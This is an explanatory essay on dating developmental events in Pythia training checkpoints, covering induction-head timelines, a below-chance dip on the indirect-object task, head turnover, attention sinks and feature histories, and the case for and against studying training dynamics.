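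Published studies differ in how precisely they date changes between checkpoints. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models and dates induction heads to around step 1,000 and function-vector heads to around step 16,000. These dates are far enough apart to make the order convincing, but eight checkpoints are too few to establish either date precisely. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a range instead, reporting that a change in Pythia-1B's grammatical accuracy took place from 128 million to 4 billion tokens.

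Gaps between checkpoints can also make a numerical comparison less precise without changing its direction. Xu dates induction in OLMo 1B to 23 billion tokens, and the point at which half of all heads rest on the first token to 264 billion. Xu summarises the delay in OLMo and OLMoE as 10 to 20 times. The preceding checkpoints in Xu's OLMo list were at 10 and 117 billion tokens, so induction still came first in that model, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 26.

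Xu's study of Pythia 1B skipped the two released checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, which are in the range where induction heads form. Anyone trying to determine when these heads form should use every checkpoint in that range.

### The course's timeline for induction heads

The notes for Neural Mechanics give a detailed timeline, which the Bau Lab credits to Olsson and colleagues. The last two columns convert it to Pythia's schedule:

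| Event | Date in the notes | Pythia step | Nearest released checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads form | 1.5 billion tokens | 715 | 512 and 1,000 |
| Induction heads begin to form | 2.0 billion | 954 | 512 and 1,000 |
| The connection between them strengthens | 2.2 billion | 1,049 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| The full circuit works | 2.5 billion | 1,192 | 1,000 and 2,000 |

This sequence does not match the original study. Olsson and colleagues place the change between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a range that starts where the course's timeline ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same range. Olsson and colleagues scored heads for previous-token attention at every checkpoint, but they do not say in the text when those heads formed or when the connection strengthened. Their separate range for the small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens, would include all four of the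 course's dates but does not establish their order.

The notes give the length of the sharp rise as about 50 million tokens in one passage and about 500 million in another. Fifty million tokens is roughly the distance between neighbouring checkpoints of the original small models, so a rise that short would have appeared as a single jump between two of them. Both figures are far below the 2.5 billion tokens the published window covers.

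The order is puzzling because an induction head has nothing to match on until the two heads are connected. A connection that only "strengthens" at 2.2 billion tokens could be a later improvement, but it can't be the first link. In the two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the heads began to connect through their weights before the circuit showed in their attention patterns. The notes also describe previous-token heads as attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is what duplicate-token heads do.

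Pythia's released checkpoints could not have established this timeline. Previous-token heads and induction heads would both first appear at step 1,000. The checkpoints would separate induction heads from the strengthened connection only because the heads formed about 50 steps before step 1,000 and the connection strengthened about 50 steps after it. In a slightly faster or slower run, both events would fall between the same two checkpoints.

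Formation times measured in one training setup also do not carry over well to another. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues give a range of 64 million to 3 billion tokens from earlier work. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a small baseline model formed them between about 15 and 30 million words. A student writing about Pythia should therefore report intervals measured in Pythia and cite the window from Olsson and colleagues as a result about the models they studied.

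### Accuracy that falls before it rises

A single interval describes a change well only if the measure moves once, in one direction. Accuracy on indirect object identification, in which the model should answer "Mary" and not "John", is an exception. *Copying Before Suppression* measures how often a model gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The released Pythia models start near 50, fall well below it and finish near 100:

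| Model | Checkpoint with the lowest accuracy | Accuracy there | Where the true low point could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Step 2,000 | 31.7% | Steps 1,000–3,000 |
| 410M | Step 2,000 | 29.3% | Steps 1,000–3,000 |
| 1B | Step 1,000 | 36.3% | Steps 512–2,000 |

The last column is wide because the true low point can come before or after the lowest measured one, and it may also be deeper. A student who measured only steps 512 and 143,000 would see accuracy rise from near chance to near perfect and miss the dip. The overall loss would not show the dip either. In the 160M model, it fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

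The dip reflects the relative probability of two names, and the model would rarely output either. At step 2,000, the 160M model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct one 1.2 per cent. Its most likely next token was neither name on 98.7 per cent of prompts.

The pattern also appeared in nine other 160M runs from *PolyPythias*, which used different seeds, data orders or initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, to between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent. The pattern appeared with two-token names as well. Accuracy on those was 7.5 per cent at step 2,000 and only 26.7 per cent at step 3,000, although performance on the ordinary prompts was already recovering. The step at which accuracy recovers therefore depends partly on the prompts.

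### Why the model prefers the wrong name

*Detection Without Suppression* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports the dip in 15 training runs covering two model families, three sizes, and nine variants of seed, data or initial weights. In Pythia-160M during the dip, a linear probe at the second "John" could tell whether the name was a repeat with 99 per cent accuracy, although the model chose the right name on only 41 per cent of prompts. This suggests that the dip isn't caused by a failure to detect the repetition.

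A probe on the untrained model reached about 89 per cent, presumably because random attention mixes in enough of the earlier tokens to reveal most repeats. Training had added about 10 points, so the 99 per cent result shows that the information was present but is weak evidence that the model had learned to detect repetition.

To test whether this information caused the wrong preference, the later paper removed the direction in the internal vectors that distinguished repeated names from new ones. If that direction were the cause, accuracy should have improved, but it fell from 31.7 to 29.0 per cent, and to 23.0 per cent when the researchers subtracted four times as much.

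The effect was different when all the model's activations at the second "John" were replaced with those from a prompt that had another name there. According to the earlier abstract, this raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. The model did better without the original information at that position during the dip but depended on it after recovery.

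As a control, the abstract reports a change of exactly 0.000 at another position. If that position comes before the second "John", the change has to be zero, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. The later paper used a stronger control, inserting random vectors at three other positions. It found sizeable effects at each, but the effect changed from helpful to harmful during training only at the second "John".

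To find the source of the wrong preference, the researchers looked for attention heads that made the prediction worse. Using separate prompts, they chose 21 of the 144 heads in the released 160M model. Replacing the outputs of these heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads supported the new name instead, which is good evidence that the heads copy names.

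The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at step 2,000. The researchers copied that head's weights from the finished model into the step-2,000 model and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and accuracy rose from 31.7 to 68.7 per cent. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3 per cent, so the head had not yet learned its function and was not just too weak. The transplant closed 35 per cent of the gap to the finished model in the 160M model, 68 per cent in the 410M model and 41 per cent in the 1B model.

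These experiments don't explain why training produces copying before suppression. The account also applies in detail only to the 160M, 410M and 1B models and to this task. On a factual recall task, accuracy fell from 56.7 per cent at step 512 to 8.3 per cent at step 3,000 before recovering to 91.7 per cent. Subject-verb agreement showed no comparable reversal.

### What the retrained run adds

Dahiya and Blondin's retrained 160M model reached its low point at step 2,850. Its copying heads first had a reliably harmful effect at step 1,800, and a group of suppressing heads first had a reliably helpful effect at step 6,000.

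*Copying Before Suppression* treats those two dates as checkpoint-resolution markers, not exact times of formation. The dates also depend on the number of prompts, because an effect counts as reliable only when its confidence interval excludes zero. More prompts could move both dates earlier, but the gap between them is large enough that their order is fairly secure.

Transferring the date of step 2,850 to the released model would be a mistake, because the two runs' losses differed by 0.287 at step 1,000. The released model's loss fell by 0.59 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and at that rate the difference corresponds to nearly 500 steps of training.

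The later maximum of 0.056 is much smaller, but it came at step 5,000, when loss was falling slowly. At the average rate between steps 3,000 and 5,000, loss takes about 700 steps to fall by that much. These conversions are rough, but they show that two runs can have similar losses and still reach the same stage hundreds of steps apart.

### When the output lags behind

A date based on a model's predictions can also be late because the model has to learn its unembedding, or readout, the table of weights that turns its last internal vector into logits. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model wrongly prefers "is" to "are", but "are" wins if the finished model's readout decodes the same vector. The vector already contained the information needed to choose "are", but the model's own readout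 did not yet express it.

He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout reorganises between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, or roughly steps 512 to 1,600. Induction heads form during an overlapping period, and only one released checkpoint falls inside the reorganisation window. To test the effect of timing, they trained 31M models on Pythia's first 10 billion tokens in the original order. Raising only the readout's learning rate made the outputs catch up with the internal vectors sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

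This problem affects the loss on the second copy but not the induction score, which depends only on attention. If the score rises one checkpoint before the loss falls, the student can decode the earlier checkpoint's final vectors with the finished model's readout and see whether the right tokens become more likely. An immature readout can't fully explain the dip in the name task, because the transplanted head reversed the preference with the early readout still in place.

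### Where to find denser checkpoints

Students who need to order events within one of Pythia's gaps have several alternatives. The download sizes and training times below are estimates, based on the file sizes and the 100 trillion operations a second used earlier:

| Option | Checkpoints | Cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahiya and Blondin's retrained Pythia-160M | 31 from step 500 to step 2,000 | 12 to 22 GB to download | It is a different run, with one seed, and ends at step 10,000 |
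| Nanda's one- to four-layer models | About 200, with about 10 between 200 and 500 million tokens | Small downloads | The models are probably too small for tasks such as the name task |
| Stanford's GPT-2 runs | 600 per run | About 0.5 GB per checkpoint for the small size | The architecture and training text differ from Pythia's |
| A two-layer model trained by the student | As many as the student wants | About an hour of training for 1 billion tokens | The results may not apply to larger models |

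The retrained Pythia-160M is the best choice for testing the order in the course's timeline. If the timeline's dates were right, previous-token heads would form about five checkpoints before induction heads, and the connection between them would strengthen about two checkpoints after that. The student only has to download files, whereas repeating the training up to step 3,000 would take about 13 hours.

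Smaller Pythia models take much less compute to retrain. By the same estimate, a 31M model would reach step 2,000 in little more than an hour, though it could take longer because small models rarely use a graphics processor fully. The student can use the original data order, as He and colleagues did. The retrained 14M model in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* has dense checkpoints up to step 20,000, but that run used a different data order and hardware.

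A short run should keep Pythia's 143,000-step learning-rate schedule and stop early, because compressing the schedule would produce a different model from Pythia at the same token count. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a longer run performed worse than models trained on those amounts with a complete schedule.

A student can date a change separately in each of the five seeds of Stanford's GPT-2 runs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used checkpoints from as early as steps 10, 20 and 40. *Copying Before Suppression* also uses two of the Stanford runs. At step 1,500, both models gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and the heads that would later suppress the wrong name had almost no effect.

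However, induction heads in GPT-2 may work differently. Olsson and colleagues found signs that GPT-2 uses the mechanism that passes along positions instead of the one that uses a previous-token head. A student who looks only for previous-token heads could miss half of such a circuit.

Training a toy model gives the most control. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses two attention-only layers with one head each and a synthetic task of matching items to labels. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer, 50M-parameter models with checkpoints from 250,000 tokens onwards, but there are none between 10 and 20 million tokens or between 100 and 200 million. Saving a checkpoint whenever the token total has grown by 10 per cent avoids such large gaps, and 24 checkpoints cover a tenfold increase in training.

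If disk space is short, a student can borrow a method from *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). The first run saves no checkpoints but records the loss and other measurements every 100 steps, along with a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights. The researchers then choose the interesting steps, repeat the run from the same seed, and save checkpoints only at those steps. The second run stops if a hash doesn't match the one from the first. The method roughly doubles the computing time and works only if training is exactly repeatable.

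*Copying Before Suppression* also reports experiments with toy models. In one task, the model must usually repeat the last of three symbols, but when the first and last symbols match, the answer is the middle one. All ten training runs fell below chance on these exceptions. A common copying rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to produce a dip, but this doesn't prove that Pythia's dip has the same cause.

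The first checkpoints of most newer public models come too late in training for this purpose. The OLMo 1B version that Xu studied has its first at 2 billion tokens, an older version at 4 billion and OLMoE at 20 billion. Induction in OLMoE may therefore have formed earlier than the 20 billion tokens Xu reports.

He and colleagues compared other recent suites. TinyLlama's checkpoints start at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's are 94 billion tokens apart. Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000, though OLMo 2 has some. For *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained their own multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters and much more frequent checkpoints to study early learning.

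The released Pythia runs may already have enough detail for studying the loss alone. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists public training-loss logs for the models from 70M to 1.4B. These logs come from the original runs, so they are a better place than the retrained model to look for a loss bump between steps 512 and 2,000, but they don't record what the attention heads were doing.

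## What training history shows that final weights do not

Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show the order of many early events, but close enough to track slower changes over the rest of training. For example, after a model has learned to continue repeated patterns, some of the induction heads responsible lose that ability while other heads gain it. The final weights show only the heads that have the ability at the end of training.

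### Turnover among induction heads

Xu looked for such turnover in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, testing every attention head at eight to ten checkpoints of each model. The test used 2,000 random sequences with one repeated pair, and a head passed if its attention to the induction target was at least 50 times its baseline. Xu calculated similar ratios for other targets, including the previous token, the earlier copy of the current token and the first token.

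Xu measured the overlap between the early and final sets of induction heads by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. In Pythia 1B, five heads passed the test at step 3,000 (6.29 billion tokens) and three passed at the end. Two heads passed both times, so the overlap was 2/6, or 0.33. One head that no longer passed at the end had a ratio of 164 at step 3,000, almost as high as the strongest head's 172. The only head that passed at the end but not at step 3,000, head 0 in layer 7, had a final ratio of 113.

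OLMoE had an overlap of 0.29, and its two strongest early heads fell from ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. OLMo's overlap was similar, at 0.33, but no head left its set, which only grew. A student who reports an overlap should therefore also list which heads left and which joined.

The overlaps stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100. However, the comparison for Pythia starts at step 3,000, and in a separate check Xu found a head with a ratio of 125 at step 1,000. Induction had therefore begun well before the comparison, which misses any heads that appeared and disappeared in between. Xu also had only one run of each model, and other runs would probably lose different heads.

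### What becomes of the heads that drop out

All three heads that dropped out in Pythia became attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is. In OLMoE, the two strongest became duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. Xu ablated these heads to find out whether the models still needed them. The table gives the change in accuracy on the induction test, in percentage points:

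| Heads removed | At the early checkpoint | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: the three that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B: the final three induction heads | Not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: all the heads that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one that became a sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: one that became a duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

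The three Pythia heads mattered a great deal at step 3,000, but by the end of training, removing them made no more difference than removing random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, the head that became a sink also stopped mattering, but the model still depended on the one that became a duplicate-token head.

Xu explains this by treating duplicate detection as one step of induction. But the standard circuit starts with a previous-token head, so a duplicate-token head fits better with the alternative mechanism that passes along positions. The ablation shows that OLMoE needs the head for this test, but it doesn't show what later heads take from it. A student who records only induction scores would miss another OLMoE head, which attended to duplicates throughout training but never scored as an induction head. Removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with an average of about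 0.5 for random heads.

The same figures show that Pythia got worse at this test after step 3,000, which Xu does not discuss. A drop of 10.2 points is possible only if accuracy at that step was at least 10.2 per cent, but the finished models score only about 4 to 5 per cent. Xu describes the induction ability as stable, and high-scoring heads do remain. Accuracy may have fallen because a finished model, with only one repeated pair to go on, gives more weight to its other predictions about the next token.

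### When attention sinks form

Sinks became common in Pythia 1B much later than induction heads:

| Step | Tokens processed | Heads that are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0% |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 20.97 billion | 29.7% |
| 38,000 | 79.7 billion | 46.1% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 57.8% |

In OLMo, the share jumped from 7.4 per cent at 117 billion tokens to 70.3 per cent at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. In OLMoE, it rose gradually to 75.8 per cent. Both models were trained on the same dataset, so the data alone cannot explain why only OLMo's share jumped.

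Induction came before most attention sinks in OLMo, but in Pythia, Xu first found both at step 3,000, so their order is unclear. Since induction had started by step 1,000, a student could count the attention sinks at that checkpoint. If there are none, induction came first. If there are any, the student cannot determine the order from the released checkpoints.

Once formed, sinks also behaved differently from induction heads. With Xu's threshold for sinks set at 50, the number in Pythia rose from 7 to 63 during training, and none stopped being a sink. They appeared earliest in the middle layers and never in the first two layers of any of the three models.

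A head labeled a sink can also be an induction head. By the end of training, all eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia 1B count as sinks, including the model's strongest induction head. Xu classifies a head by its highest ratio, so that head must attend even more strongly to the first token than to the induction target. Of Xu's tests, only ablation shows whether a sink still contributes to induction.

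### Abilities that appear and then vanish

A finished model can also lack an ability that it had earlier. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle tokens they have never learned anything about. A reader of "the gluck is wug" can tell from the sentence alone that "gluck" is a noun. The researchers call a model's equivalent skill structural in-context learning, and they test it by replacing a token's embedding vector with random numbers.

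Most of their evidence on real language comes from three of the MultiBERTs, retrained copies of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They inserted random vectors in place of the noun and adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" and tested whether a probe could tell which was which. The probe's accuracy rose early in the models' training and fell to chance by the end.

They found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B with a different task:

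> All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are

The right answer is Z, and accuracy measures how often the model gives Z a higher probability than Y, so guessing gives 50 per cent. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose briefly and then fell below chance.

A score below chance means the model preferred Y. An induction head would produce this mistake, because Y followed "all X are" the first time. The failure would then resemble the dip in the name task, where copying also favoured the wrong answer. Ablating the induction heads at a late checkpoint would test this explanation.

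The timing of the peak is uncertain because Anand and colleagues used step 0, step 1,000 and every 5,000 steps after that, skipping the released checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 6,000. A student would naturally start with those checkpoints, along with steps 256 and 512.

Anand and colleagues suggest that the model relies on context early in training because its embeddings hold little information. Later, the embeddings store facts such as a word's part of speech, and the model relies on those instead. In small models, resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps preserved this use of context. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for 2,000 steps, giving about 10 per cent of the tokens random embeddings. Accuracy on unseen tokens rose from 2 to 93 per cent, while accuracy with letters barely changed.

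It is less clear whether the model loses the mechanism itself. At the start of training, every embedding is random, so a random vector looks like any other token. Later, a random vector is unlike anything the model has processed for a long time, and an intact mechanism might fail because the input is unusual. GPT-2's quick recovery is consistent with both explanations. The early checkpoints do show that the architecture can perform the task, which someone testing only the final model might doubt.

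*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a different decline, in how closely a model's predictions match human reading times. The match is closest around the time that specialised attention heads form, then gets worse even though the model keeps improving at predicting text.

### The order in which parts form

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to track more than attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as word endings or phrases that link sentences.

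A dictionary learned from the finished model may not work on earlier checkpoints. He et al. trained one on the final readout of Pythia-160M, and it failed on early checkpoints. Separate dictionaries for 32 checkpoints worked better but gave no way to match features between them. One solution is to train a single dictionary on all the checkpoints, with separate input and output weights for each. *Crosscoding Through Time* does this and compares the size of a feature's output weights across checkpoints. If they are large only at late checkpoints, the feature formed late.

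Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features that responded to the same tokens. They call a feature a carrier if it lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 37 of which already existed at step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 29 of which already existed at that step.

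The definition of a carrier guarantees that carriers form fairly early, because the last four checkpoints begin at step 40,000 and a feature that appeared later could not qualify. But the definition does not require most carriers to exist by step 1,000, so the finding that they do is informative.

Stecher and colleagues also report that new features appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. The spacing of the checkpoints could produce much of this difference. Two dictionaries rarely match perfectly, so every comparison finds some apparently new features. If each comparison found the same number, the rate per step would be 40 times higher over the first gap of 1,000 steps than over a later gap of 40,000.

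The strongest evidence that a feature's history matters comes from ablation. The researchers compared the carriers with features that were equally broad in the finished model but had not lasted as long. The table gives the rise in loss when they removed each group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model | Carriers | Similar features with shorter histories |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) |
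| 410M | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |

The intervals overlap for the smaller model but are far apart for the larger one. They reflect variation in the test text but not variation between training runs, so the comparison is worth repeating on other seeds.

By step 1,000, carriers mostly responded to the same things as in the finished model, but the directions they add to the model's vectors kept changing. Giving the finished model's carriers their step-1,000 directions did about as much damage as removing the carriers. The rest of the model also changed after step 1,000, so the later layers may respond differently to the old directions. The features may therefore still have had an effect at step 1,000.

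Stecher and colleagues could also predict which features would last. Given one future carrier and one other feature at step 1,000, their method picked the carrier about 80 per cent of the time. It was more successful than Li's attempt to identify, from its weights, the head that would become the previous-token head. But Stecher and colleagues were measuring features that already existed, whereas Li was trying to predict a head that had not yet formed.

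Xu found a different early sign in attention heads by estimating how many directions a head's outputs use. For the head that became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, the number rose from about 3 at step 64 to 27 at step 256, when the head still showed no induction. The number also rises in heads that take on other functions, so a rise indicates that a head is specialising but not what it will do.

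*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that, across several studies, features for individual tokens and surface patterns form before more abstract ones. This order doesn't show that the later features depend on the earlier ones. Experiments on BERT-style models come closer to showing dependence. Attention heads that follow sentence structure formed just before the models improved at difficult grammar, and suppressing that structure delayed the improvement.

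### The case for studying development

In *Interpretability Creationism*, the researcher Naomi Saphra compares some structures in a trained model to the human tailbone, because they may be left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer serve a purpose. Saphra recommends also applying any analysis of a finished model to several earlier checkpoints.

In one example from Saphra's own work, text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into groups that handled new inputs differently. The groups might have been separate outcomes, or one might have been a stage that its members would eventually leave. Both explanations fit the final weights, but checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it as training continued. This supports the view that the groups were separate outcomes.

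In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra also questions ablation in finished models. Removing a neuron might ruin a model's French because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts, not because it deals with French. A connection between the neuron and French is more plausible if the neuron's function and the model's French developed together.

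In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that researchers should predict a model's properties during training and intervene before unwanted ones develop. Memorisation research offers some support, since partly trained checkpoints are better than smaller finished models at predicting which passages the finished model will memorise. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that in nearly all demonstrations of early warning signs, researchers studied the completed mechanism first and then searched earlier checkpoints for signs of it.

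That survey also argues that the timing of formation gives causal evidence that a single checkpoint cannot. But its example is the smeared-key experiment, which required training new models. Downloaded Pythia checkpoints can show only that two things developed together. Saphra likewise writes that causal claims require interventions. Trott supports the developmental approach in *How a model got its weights* but calls it "by no means a panacea".

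### The case for starting with the finished model

Nanda recommends starting with the finished model because networks are already confusing objects with many dimensions, and time adds another. Much of what happens during training is also strange and irrelevant to the question at hand. Nanda finds training dynamics interesting but doubts that anyone needs them to understand a finished system, except possibly if models are full of "vestigial organs" from early training.

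The evidence on such leftovers partly supports Nanda's advice. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, and researchers once thought they were important. As Biderman and colleagues recount in their position paper, experiments showed that these neurons harm performance before another study traced them to early training, which explained why they existed. Likewise, ablating the three former induction heads in the finished Pythia 1B is enough to show that induction no longer depends on them, but the earlier checkpoints are needed to show that it once did.

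Nanda later put more weight on practical results. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, describes a shift away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering models. In what Nanda and others now call pragmatic interpretability, researchers can use any method and judge it by how well it performs on tasks relevant to safety. By that standard, studying checkpoints is worthwhile when it solves a problem that simpler methods do not.

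For a student, the choice depends on the question:

| Question | What the student needs |
|---|---|
| Which heads show the induction pattern? | The final checkpoint |
| Does the model depend on them? | The final checkpoint, with ablation |
| Does an induction head read a previous-token head's output? | The final checkpoint, using the weights |
| Did other heads do this work earlier? | Several checkpoints |
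| Has the model lost an ability? | Several checkpoints |
| Did a head's formation cause an ability to develop? | New training runs with a controlled change |

A laptop can measure ten checkpoints of a small model in minutes, so computing time is a weak reason to avoid them. Interpreting the results is the greater difficulty, because ten checkpoints of Pythia-160M give the student 1,440 induction scores to make sense of instead of 144.

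Step 0, before training begins, is the most useful checkpoint to add to a study of the finished model. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible interpretations of a model with random weights. If a method finds the same structure before and after training, the structure may come from the input text or the method itself. A third checkpoint shortly after induction heads form, such as step 3,000, is enough to show turnover like that in Pythia 1B. The student can then decide whether a longer series is worth the effort.

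### Whether students learn more this way

This research shows that checkpoints contain information that final weights lack, but none of it measured students, who may still learn more from a simpler exercise. The Bau Lab lists connecting training dynamics to a model's final behaviour among the objectives for its week on the subject, but an objective is not evidence of how much students learn. The claim that checkpoint exercises give students a better understanding of models is still untested.

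A teacher could test whether studying checkpoints helps students by randomly dividing a class into two groups. One would spend all its hours on the finished model, and the other would split the same number of hours between the finished model and its checkpoints. Both would then answer questions about an unfamiliar model. Some questions should concern the final weights, such as which heads to ablate first, because the second group might do worse on those. Others should test causal reasoning, such as whether an ablation result shows that a head's formation caused an ability to develop.

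One class would probably be too small for a clear answer. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80 per cent power takes about 64 students per group. With ten per group, the same test could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be very large for a change in one assignment. Several courses would need to use the same questions and combine their results.
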